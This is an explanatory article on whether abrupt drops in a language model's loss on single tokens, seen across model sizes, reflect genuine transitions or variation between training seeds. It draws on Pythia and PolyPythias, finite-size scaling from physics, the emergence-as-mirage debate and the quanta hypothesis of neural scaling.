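# Are sharp drops in a language model's per-token loss real transitions or noise between random seeds?

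## The loss on one token, model scale and training seeds

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of coming next. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the token that actually follows. As developers add parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets), the loss averaged over a large body of text falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve.

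The loss on single tokens is less orderly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss on about ten million tokens across a family of models of different sizes. On most tokens the loss improved at several sizes, but on some it hardly moved and then dropped at one size. Such a drop suggests that the larger networks had learned some discrete thing that the smaller ones had not. It may instead reflect chance in training, because each point on such a curve usually comes from a single run, which may happen to turn out well or badly on that token.

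### Loss in bits

The token in question is always one position in one text, say the last word of a particular sentence on a particular web page. If the model gives probability $p$ to the correct token at that position, the per-token loss is

$$\ell = -\log_2 p$$

and its unit is the bit. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit. A probability of 0.71 gives about 0.5 bits, and a probability of 0.02 gives about 5.6 bits. A model that spread its bets evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 15.6 bits everywhere. (Many papers use the natural logarithm instead and give losses in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

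Each halving of the probability of the correct token adds one bit to the loss, whatever the starting probability. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 therefore lowers the loss as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1. On a token that a model predicts poorly, a visible fall in loss can come from a change of a few percentage points in probability.

Michaud and colleagues found that per-token losses near zero are by far the most common, and that larger models have them on a larger share of tokens. These tokens add little to the average loss, which comes mostly from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits.

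### The smooth average

The average of the per-token loss over many tokens follows, to a good approximation, a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, since nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the part of the loss that shrinks as the model grows. $A$ sets how large it is, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks.

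Michaud and colleagues left out $E$ and measured an exponent of 0.083 on six models, which means that a model ten times larger has about 17% less loss. They excluded a seventh, larger model that lay off the line. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the same losses with $E$ included, which changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, also include $E$ and get 0.191 for the same family of models on recent web text, so a model ten times larger has about 36% less loss above $E$. The exponent is therefore quite sensitive to how the curve is fitted, though the curve's smoothness is not in dispute.

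A smooth average loss is weak evidence about any single token. If one token in ten million falls from 5.6 bits to 0.5, the average moves by about 0.0000005 bits, which is too little to see on a plot. The average can be smooth even if the loss on every token drops abruptly, as long as the drops happen at different model sizes. Michaud and colleagues proposed something close to this, in which networks acquire discrete pieces of knowledge that they call quanta.

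### Scaling curves and training curves

Two kinds of plot show per-token loss, and they are easy to confuse because the loss falls from left to right in both. A scaling curve plots loss against model size, and each point is a separately trained model. A training curve plots loss against training steps for one model in one run, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

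On either plot, a sharp drop is a plateau, then a fall over a short stretch of the axis, then a lower plateau, whatever the cause. On a training curve, the drop is a change in a single network. The model at step 51,000 is the model at step 50,000 after a thousand more updates, and its prediction improved somewhere in between. A drop on a scaling curve, by contrast, is a difference between two networks that share no weights and may differ in more than size.

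### What a seed fixes

A training program sets the network's initial weights at random and shuffles the training text. It gets its random numbers from a generator, which turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. Two runs of the same program with the same seed therefore produce the same model, apart from small rounding differences on parallel hardware. A different seed gives different initial weights and usually a different order of data. Seed variance is the resulting spread in loss on the same token among models that differ only in their seed.

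The average loss varies little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of training on limited text, reports a standard deviation of about 0.0082 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model that varied both initial weights and data order. Varying only the weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the order gave 0.0072. Five runs give only rough estimates, but either source of chance alone seems to produce nearly the whole spread, so holding one of them fixed reduces it only slightly. This spread can still be the main uncertainty in a measured average. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) defines its prediction target as an average over both seeds and text, and in five runs of a 50-million-parameter model, the seed contributed more uncertainty than the limited amount of test text did.

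Finer measurements vary more between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy on several benchmarks differed greatly between them, and still differed substantially when only the initial weights changed, while perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) stayed relatively stable. This is expected, because random variation that lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others cancels in an average over millions of tokens but not in the loss on a single token.

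Disagreement between models shrinks slowly as they get larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured it by how much pooling the models' predictions lowers the loss. Across several public model families, including some whose members differ in more than their seed, disagreement shrank with model size $N$ as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.118 and 0.200. At ten times the size, about 63% to 76% of it remains. Among Pythia models that differed only in their seed, it shrank even more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict.

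### Why the same seed number does not help

Researchers commonly use the same seed number for every size when they compare models, but this does not remove chance from the scaling curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the initial weights from one seed have "no meaningful relation between different model sizes".

If two models have layers 512 and 768 numbers wide, and the program fills each weight matrix row by row from the same stream of random numbers, the 513th number starts the second row of the smaller matrix but still falls in the first row of the larger one. From there on, the same numbers go in different places, and if the larger model has extra layers, those have no counterpart in the smaller one. The first 512 numbers do line up, but a weight's effect depends on the weights around it, and those differ. A scaling curve that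 uses the same seed at every point therefore has a new draw of initial weights at every point.

Networks of different sizes can be trained on the same text in the same order. This removes one difference between the runs, but chance still affects the results because the networks start from unrelated initial weights.

### Pythia and PolyPythias

Most of the evidence on single tokens comes from the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built to study how language models develop. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, in the same order. EleutherAI added two smaller sizes, 14 million and 31 million, in November 2023, according to a copy of the project's changelog on Ecosyste.ms.

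Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so after step 1,000 the checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and any drop in the loss that takes fewer tokens than that appears as a single jump.

The original suite had one training run per model size on the standard Pile. Biderman and colleagues considered repeating the runs with different seeds but decided against it, estimating that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. They did train a second copy of each model on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, but because the training text differs, that copy cannot be treated as a run with a new seed.

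van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, filled part of the gap with nine more runs at each of the five smallest sizes. Together with the originals that makes ten seeds per size and fifty runs, all with the full set of checkpoints.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Runs on the standard Pile | GPU-hours for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 10 | – |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 10 | – |
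| 70M | 6 | 512 | 10 | 510 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 10, plus 6 special runs | 1,030 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 10 | 2,540 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 1 | 4,830 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1 | 7,120 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 1 | 14,240 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 1 | 33,500 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 1 | 72,300 |

The GPU-hours in the last column explain where the repeats stop. At those rates, nine further runs would take about 23,000 GPU-hours at 410M and about 650,000 at 12B. The models also differ in shape as well as size. The 1.0B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has eight fewer layers, so a drop in loss between the two could be partly due to shape.

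The new runs change the initial weights and the data together, so a difference between two of them cannot be traced to either one. The training software shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed changes where each document is cut and which documents share a sequence, as well as when they appear. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore call the data change "batch composition" rather than data order. The model card for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* also lists six runs at 160M that separate the two effects, three that change only the data order and three that change only the initial weights.

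The ten seeds at a given size mostly behave alike. Their accuracy on standard tests is consistent, and they go through the main phases of learning at similar steps. The exceptions are seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, whose training loss spiked and whose accuracy fell well below that of the other seeds. These two make up a fifth of the runs at 410M, the largest size with repeats, so results at that size can depend on whether an analyst includes them. Seeds are also less consistent in their individual answers than in their overall accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at around 0.5.

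Single runs remain common elsewhere, also because of cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports one run for most of its configurations and three seeds for the most important one, a 3-billion-parameter model. The average gain from the tested method barely changed between seeds (1.7 to 1.9 points). Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a small harm or a clear benefit.

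### A transition or a lucky run

Michaud and colleagues had encountered a mild form of the problem in 2023. When they trained small networks on an artificial task, the curves across model sizes were noisier than the curves across amounts of data, and they suggested that the initial weights might influence which skills a network learned. In January 2026, Eric Michaud asked whether the sharp drops in a language model's loss on single tokens are real or come from variation between seeds. Michaud credited the objection to Naomi Saphra, a co-author of both *PolyPythias* and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

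Whether a sharp drop is a real transition or seed noise affects what to expect from a larger model. Suppose the loss on some token is 5.6 bits at every size up to 160M and 0.5 bits at 410M. If 410M parameters are enough to learn whatever the prediction needs and 160M are not, a new seed at 410M should again give about 0.5 bits, and so should a billion-parameter model. But if only one run in five at 410M reaches the low loss, and the plotted run was that one, the billion-parameter model may well be back at 5.6 bits, so the forecast should be a probability. Zhao and colleagues argue that, for this reason, extrapolating to larger models requires estimating both the chance that a run succeeds and the performance of a successful run. The chance of success can't be estimated from one run per size, and the Pythia family has no repeated runs above 410M.

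## What would make a sharp drop a phase transition

Researchers often call a sharp drop a phase transition, by analogy with boiling water. No scaling curve, as it stands, can meet the strict definition used in physics. A drop can more easily meet the looser definitions common in machine learning, but meeting them is weaker evidence of how a larger model will behave.

### The strict sense

Physicists describe a transition using a control parameter, which the experimenter varies, and an order parameter, which characterises the state of the whole system. Temperature is a common control parameter, and density can be an order parameter. At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. For example, water at its boiling point turns into vapour more than a thousand times less dense. At a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump, but its curve has a kink or another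 point where it isn't smooth. For example, the magnetisation of a heated magnet falls gradually to zero at a certain temperature and stays at zero as the temperature rises further. Mathematicians call such a point non-analytic, because no power series around it reproduces the curve on both sides.

Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system has such a point. In a system with finitely many states, a state with energy $E_i$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E_i/T}$ at temperature $T$. Any average is a ratio of finite sums of smooth functions of $T$, so it is smooth too. A litre of water has about $10^{25}$ molecules, enough that its difference from an infinite system is too small to measure.

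Simulated systems are much smaller, so the rounding is easy to see. *Finite size scaling of the balls in boxes model* calculates it for a toy system with a first-order transition. The width of the steep part of the curve is inversely proportional to the system's size, and the slope grows in proportion to the size, becoming infinite only in an infinite system. The apparent threshold also moves towards its infinite-size position as the system grows. Physicists therefore simulate several sizes and check whether the change sharpens at the expected rate, a method called finite-size scaling.

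### Two outcomes near the threshold

Near a first-order transition, a finite system is usually in one phase or the other rather than in between. *Phase transitions in quantum chromodynamics*, a physics review, derives this from the probability distribution of the system's energy, which has two peaks near the transition, one for each coexisting phase. The system flips between the phases less often as its volume grows.

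In the simplest case, the advantage of the second phase is proportional both to the size $V$ of the system and to the distance of the control parameter $\kappa$ from its threshold $\kappa_c$. The share of observations that find the system in the second phase is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-cV(\kappa - \kappa_c)}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. This share rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about $4.4/(cV)$, so a system ten times larger has a window a tenth as wide. Within the window the average over many observations changes smoothly, although nearly every single observation lies close to one of two values.

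Two peaks are not enough to establish a first-order transition. *Detecting Multiple Phase Transitions in Lattice Systems with Intrinsic Dimensions* (2026) treats them as only suggestive on small lattices, because on larger lattices they may stay apart or merge into one broad peak. *First-order phase transitions in the three-dimensional Blume-Capel ferromagnet* (2026) shows both strong and weak separation in a model magnet. Well inside the first-order region, states between the peaks become much rarer as the system grows. Near the proposed end of that region, there are still two peaks, but the dip between them is shallow and hardly changes with system size.

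### What could grow in a language model

A physicist can vary the temperature and then repeat the experiment on a larger sample. On a scaling curve, the horizontal axis is already the size of the model, so letting the number of parameters go to infinity only moves past the drop. The number of parameters is also a whole number, so a smooth curve can always be drawn through the points, however steep the drop.

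The strict definition requires varying the size of the system as well as a control parameter. Training step could serve as the control parameter and model size as the system size. The test would then be whether the drop takes up a shrinking fraction of training as models grow. The share of relevant text in the training data could also be the control parameter. Adding seeds is no substitute for varying model size, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the outcomes at one size.

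Theorists have done something like this for very simple networks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it suddenly generalises to new ones. For a two-layer network that learns modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), Rubin and colleagues derived a potential with one minimum for memorising and another for generalising. The network's state jumps when the other minimum becomes the more stable one, as at a first-order transition. Hong and Hong also cite a caution from Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor there. A small physical system keeps flipping between phases, but a finished training run has a single outcome, so the distribution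 has to come from many seeds.

Most machine-learning papers use the term more loosely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody could have foreseen from smaller models. In the paper's examples, performance is close to random up to some scale and well above random after it. A change can meet this definition without being discontinuous, and the threshold can depend on the model family as well as the task. On one arithmetic benchmark, performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family and at 68 billion in LaMDA, a family of Google models. Other papers use the term for any abrupt reorganisation during training. For a single token, a modest definition would be that models have either learned what they need to predict it or not, with few in between.

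### Four accounts of one drop

Suppose again that the loss on a token is 5.6 bits at 160M parameters and 0.5 bits at 410M, with one run at each size. At least four explanations fit these two points. They differ in the expected loss at each size, meaning the average over all possible seeds, and in how the losses from individual seeds scatter around it.

**(a) A common jump.** The expected loss falls abruptly at a certain scale. Almost every run below that scale has a high loss, and almost every run above it has a low one.

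**(b) Scattered jumps.** The loss drops abruptly in every run, but at a different point in each, so the expected loss falls gradually over the range where the drops occur.

**(c) Two groups.** Some runs end with a high loss and others with a low one, and the success probability $q$ rises gradually with size. The mean and the standard deviation across seeds are then

$$\text{mean} = q\,\ell_{\text{low}} + (1-q)\,\ell_{\text{high}}, \qquad \text{s.d.} \approx (\ell_{\text{high}} - \ell_{\text{low}})\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

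if the runs within each group differ little. With the losses above and a success probability of 0.2, the mean is about 4.6 bits and the standard deviation about 2.0, though no single run has a loss near 4.6.

**(d) Noise.** The expected loss falls smoothly and the runs scatter around it in a single group. The sharp drop appears because the plotted run at 160M landed above the expected loss, the one at 410M landed below it, or both.

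| Account | Mean across seeds | Spread across seeds | Shape of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Common jump | Falls abruptly at one scale | Small, except perhaps at the threshold | One group on each side of the threshold |
| (b) Scattered jumps | Falls gradually | Large where some runs have dropped and others have not | Two groups in that range, one outside it |
| (c) Two groups | Falls gradually as the success probability rises | Largest when half the runs succeed | Two groups over a wide range of sizes, with shifting shares |
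| (d) Noise | Falls smoothly | Large enough to produce the drop by chance | One broad group that shifts gradually |

Scattered jumps and two groups look the same on a scaling curve. Each run has only one model size, so the curve can show only the share of runs with a low loss at each size. A training curve can distinguish them because it follows a single run over time. If the jumps are scattered, every run drops eventually, whereas with two groups some runs level off at the high loss. But if larger models tend to drop earlier and all runs stop at step 143,000, the share that has dropped by then rises with size, so scattered jumps in training produce two groups on the scaling curve.

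A jump shared by all seeds differs only in degree from a split of the seeds into two groups. A first-order transition in a finite system also produces two groups whose shares shift, but only over a narrow range of the control parameter. If both groups appear at 70M, 160M and 410M parameters, the range is wide, and calling any one of these sizes the threshold would be misleading.

Zhao and colleagues argue that models trained with different random seeds fall into two groups, failed and successful, and report these groups on several tasks even when they measure a continuous loss. They point out that the most common outcome switches from failure to success at some scale, while the mean and the probability of success change gradually. A curve with one run per size tends to follow the most common outcome, so it can jump even though the distribution changes gradually. The difference between a failed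 and a successful model is still real, whereas under the noise account the two models differ only in degree.

Noise between seeds can produce the same mean and standard deviation as two separate groups of runs. If half the runs have a loss of 5.6 bits and half have a loss of 0.5 bits, the mean is 3.05 bits and the standard deviation is 2.55 bits, but a broad distribution with a single peak at 3.05 could match both. Telling them apart requires looking at enough individual runs to see whether any losses fall near the middle.

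### Jumps that come from the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. It assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly with model size, for instance as a power law, so that the probability $p$ of a correct token rises smoothly. If a benchmark gives credit only when all $k$ tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, accuracy is about $p^k$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens, $k(1-p)$, falls from 2.5 to 0.5. A pass mark makes the jump sharper still. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, a pass/fail measure jumps from 0 to 1 where a hidden score crosses the pass mark, although the score grows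 smoothly with the logarithm of scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. Even the smallest models, whose accuracy was zero on a small test, scored above chance when given more questions. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of a hand-made list of jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some will show a jump by chance. A search for sharp drops across ten million tokens is even more likely to find some by chance.

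But continuous measures do not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two large collections of exam questions. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where it finds that discontinuities remain, including modular arithmetic and the transliteration of phonetic script. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that models cannot have emergent abilities.

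Wei and colleagues had already compared accuracy with loss in 2022, on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly. Up to about 27 billion parameters, accuracy stayed close to random while the loss on the correct answer fell steadily. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell too. Larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities to any answer, right or wrong, so the loss on the right answer could fall before the models got better at telling the two apart. At a certain scale the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separated, and accuracy rose. One of the three tasks has only 32 questions, so its curves may be noisy. In these cases accuracy stayed flat during a real improvement, and the smooth loss curve didn't show when the models began to discriminate between the answers.

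Most of the metric argument does not apply to per-token loss. The loss is measured on a single token, so errors cannot compound over an answer, and there is no threshold for counting the answer as correct. It also doesn't depend on the number of test questions, because anyone with access to the model can read the token's probability directly. The argument's premise that loss falls smoothly is also weaker here, since there is good evidence for it when loss is averaged over many tokens, but it is disputed for single tokens.

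Some distortion remains because the loss is a logarithm. When a token's probability rises steadily from a low value, the loss drops steeply at first. The logarithm cannot make a gradual change discontinuous, but it can affect the shape of the distribution of losses across seeds. Loss cannot go below zero, so runs that predict the token well cluster just above it. With few seeds, that cluster and a long tail of worse runs could look like two separate groups.

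### Logarithmic axes and coarse grids

A logarithmic horizontal axis can make a slow change look like a step. Suppose the loss's excess over its final value is proportional to $e^{-t/\tau}$ after $t$ steps, where $\tau$ is a constant. The excess falls to 90% of its initial value after $0.105\,\tau$ steps and to 10% after $2.30\,\tau$ steps. Those times differ by a factor of 22 whatever $\tau$ is, so a slow drop takes up the same width on a logarithmic axis as a fast one.

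With $\tau$ at 10,000 steps, the excess falls to 90% of its initial value by about step 1,050 and to 10% by about step 23,000. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the first 1,050 steps fill almost three fifths of the width and look like a long plateau, whereas on a linear axis they fill less than 1% and the loss appears to fall from the start. Ordinary exponential decay is therefore enough to explain a drop that spans a roughly 20-fold increase in training steps.

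Drops between neighbouring PolyPythias models are much narrower than that. Van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes, each 2.2 to 2.6 times larger than the one before, so a logarithmic axis alone cannot explain a plateau that ends in a nearly complete drop between two neighbouring sizes. But the sizes are too far apart to show the drop's true width. A loss that jumps at 300M parameters and a loss that falls steadily from 160M to 410M would give the same two points, and training more seeds at those sizes could not distinguish them.

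Wider gaps between model sizes make it harder to tell a sharp drop from a gradual one. The GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ by a factor of 26, so a simple exponential decline could go from 90% to 10% between them. They list sparse sampling of large models as one cause of apparent sharpness, along with the metric and the size of the test.

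Successive Pythia checkpoints differ in step count by a factor of 2 early in training, but by a factor of only about 1.01 around step 100,000. A late drop on a training curve can therefore be located far more precisely than any drop between model sizes.

### A reported transition in small transformers

In November 2025, Hong and Hong reported transition-like changes within training in their own experiment. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer (the standard architecture for language models) to predict the next character in about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, using five seeds. At each checkpoint, they had the model generate 30,000 characters, split the output into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred anywhere in the training text.

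Several measures, averaged over the seeds, changed around steps 230 to 250. The mean length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of distinct wrong words peaked and then fell sharply. The number of distinct correct words kept growing quickly until about step 400. Training and validation loss stayed smooth throughout. The plots use a linear step axis, so logarithmic scaling doesn't explain the changes.

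This result can't be called a phase transition in the strict sense, because an experiment with a single model size can't show whether the change sharpens as the system grows. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling to future work, and also whether the transition is first-order or continuous. They suggest, however, that the temporary surge in wrong words resembles the crossing of a barrier at a first-order transition. Of the four accounts, the result looks most like a common jump, but over training steps rather than model sizes. If the five runs had changed at widely different steps, the averages would have changed more gradually. The experiment doesn't test how the success probability depends on model size.

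The metric is a more serious problem. A correct "you" requires three correct characters in a row, so smooth improvement on each character can produce a late, rapid rise in correct words. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same argument about exact match. Hong and Hong reply that several continuous measures change together, and conclude that the change is not an artefact of any one metric. But these measures all depend on the same division of the text into correct and incorrect words, so they would tend to move together anyway.

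One of the measures is the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean, which is 1 for independent random events that follow a Poisson distribution. Hong and Hong counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words. The index fell from near 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. They interpret this exchange as a sign of reorganisation, but rising accuracy alone could produce it. If each word is correct with probability $r$, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean $21r$ and variance $21r(1-r)$. The index is then $1-r$ for correct words and $r$ for incorrect ones, so as the model improves, the first falls and the second rises towards 1.

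The smooth average loss does not rule out abrupt drops at individual positions either. A more direct test would track the loss at fixed positions, such as the last letter of a particular "you", separately in each of the five runs.

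## The theory that predicts sharp drops on single tokens

In 2023 Michaud and colleagues gave a reason to expect sharp drops on single tokens, the quantization hypothesis or quanta hypothesis. It makes three assumptions about what a network has to learn in order to predict text:

1. Prediction depends on a large number of separate pieces of knowledge and skills, the quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
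2. Some quanta lower the average loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which the quanta help to predict text follow a power law.

A quantum can be a fact, a rule or a small algorithm. In a 2023 interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, one of Michaud's examples is the rule that a comma often follows "however". Even small models learn this rule because it is useful so often. A fact about one physicist might help with one token in a million or a billion, so a small network does better to use its limited capacity for grammar.

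A skill is "discrete" in the sense that, for most of training, it is either practically absent or practically complete. It still takes more than a single step to appear, because training changes the weights gradually. Michaud's example is continuing a repeated sequence, where a model that has seen A B C earlier in a text predicts C when it sees A B again. This requires several parts of the network to work together. The weights may move steadily closer to ones that can do the task, but the loss reflects partial success only during a short window.

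### From separate skills to a smooth average

Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used, and let $p_k$ be the share of tokens that depend on quantum $k$. The power law is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$, the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that every token depends on exactly one quantum, and that its loss is $b$ before the network learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

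$$L(n) = a\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

For large $n$, an integral approximates the remaining sum well:

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The average loss is therefore

$$L(n) \approx L_\infty + C\,n^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_\infty = a, \quad C = \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

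In a numerical example with $\alpha = 1$, $\zeta(2) \approx 1.645$, so the most common quantum is used for 61% of tokens, the second most common for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. The example also assumes losses of 5.6 bits before learning and 0.5 bits after.

| Quanta learned | Tokens whose quantum is missing | Average loss (bits) | Fall in the average from the next quantum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
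| 1 | 39% | 2.50 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.531 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.503 | 0.000003 |

Beyond 10 quanta, each tenfold increase in their number cuts the average loss in excess of 0.5 bits by a factor of nearly ten. The 101st quantum lowers the average loss by only 0.0003 bits, but it lowers the loss by the full 5.1 bits on the 0.006% of tokens that need it.

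Real language models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia. With that exponent, the most common quantum would be needed for about 8% of tokens. A network that had learned a million quanta would still lack the right one for about 30% of tokens, and it would need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its excess loss.

Michaud and colleagues turn this into a scaling law for model size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Then $n$ is proportional to $N$, and the exponent for model size is also $\alpha$. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number $\tau$ of relevant examples to learn a quantum. A training set of $D$ tokens has about $Dp_k$ examples for quantum $k$, so the network learns the quanta up to the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. This gives $n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and an exponent of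 $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for data. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The result still holds under some changes to the assumptions. For example, if rarer quanta start from a higher loss, the average loss is still close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the theory to derive a joint law in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

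### Forerunners

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed a learner that memorises the label of every item it has seen and fails on all others. If the frequency of item $i$ is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the expected error after $n$ examples falls as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Michaud and colleagues later derived the same exponent for how loss scales with the amount of data.

Hutter also studied how much single runs vary. The chance that an item of frequency $\theta$ has not appeared in a run's first $n$ training examples is about $e^{-n\theta}$, so at $n = 1/\theta$ about 37% of runs still lack it. Michaud and colleagues reduce this variation by requiring many examples per quantum. If the threshold is 100 examples, the count for a quantum near it typically varies by about 10% between runs. So even if learning is perfectly discrete, runs that draw different training data will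 differ in which quanta near the threshold they have learned.

Nanda (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, found plateaus followed by rapid falls in loss when small transformers learned algorithmic tasks. Nanda speculated that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many such changes at different times, and proposed that they happen because a skill often needs several parts of a network to work together. While all the parts are weak, improving one hardly lowers the loss, so training strengthens each slowly. As each part improves, the others become more useful, and progress accelerates.

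### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic task in which the skills are separate by design. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits. The correct answer is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are on and 0 otherwise.

If a network finds only two of the three bits, its loss stays at 1 bit, the same as for a random guess, because the remaining bit flips the answer half the time. Subtask $i$ appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha = 0.4$.

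The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. Networks that were larger or trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than expected, with the number of steps growing as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, which explains less than half of the gap. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the rest, since the loss reaches zero once a network has solved all 500, which steepens the end of the curve.

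When Michaud and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the exponent for model size was lower than predicted at small $\alpha$ and higher than predicted at large $\alpha$. They suggest that a network's size affects both how much it can hold and how well training works. The exponent for data was much higher than predicted at small $\alpha$, probably because they measured each network at its lowest test loss, before it had learned all the subtasks it eventually would. When they included the subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew with the data roughly as predicted.

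In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why rare subtasks are quick to learn. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, and the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. In their simplified model, skills compete for the weight updates. With plain gradient descent, a rare skill's learning time is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, as the quanta theory assumes. Adam, the optimiser that Michaud and colleagues used, rescales the updates, so a rare skill progresses much faster once the common one no longer dominates them. Learning time then increases less with rarity than the theory assumes.

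### How a smooth process gives a sharp drop

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, point out that the 2023 paper did not connect the quanta to the way a network trains. They supply a connection for multitask sparse parity. In their model the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. As a fraction of its final value, the strength of skill $k$ after training time $t$ is

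$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_0}-1\right)e^{-c\,p_k t}}$$

where $r_0$ is the fraction at the start and $c$ is a constant. The model reproduces the theory's exponents for model size, data and training time. After fitting one constant to a single skill, Nam and colleagues could also predict when a two-layer network would learn the other skills.

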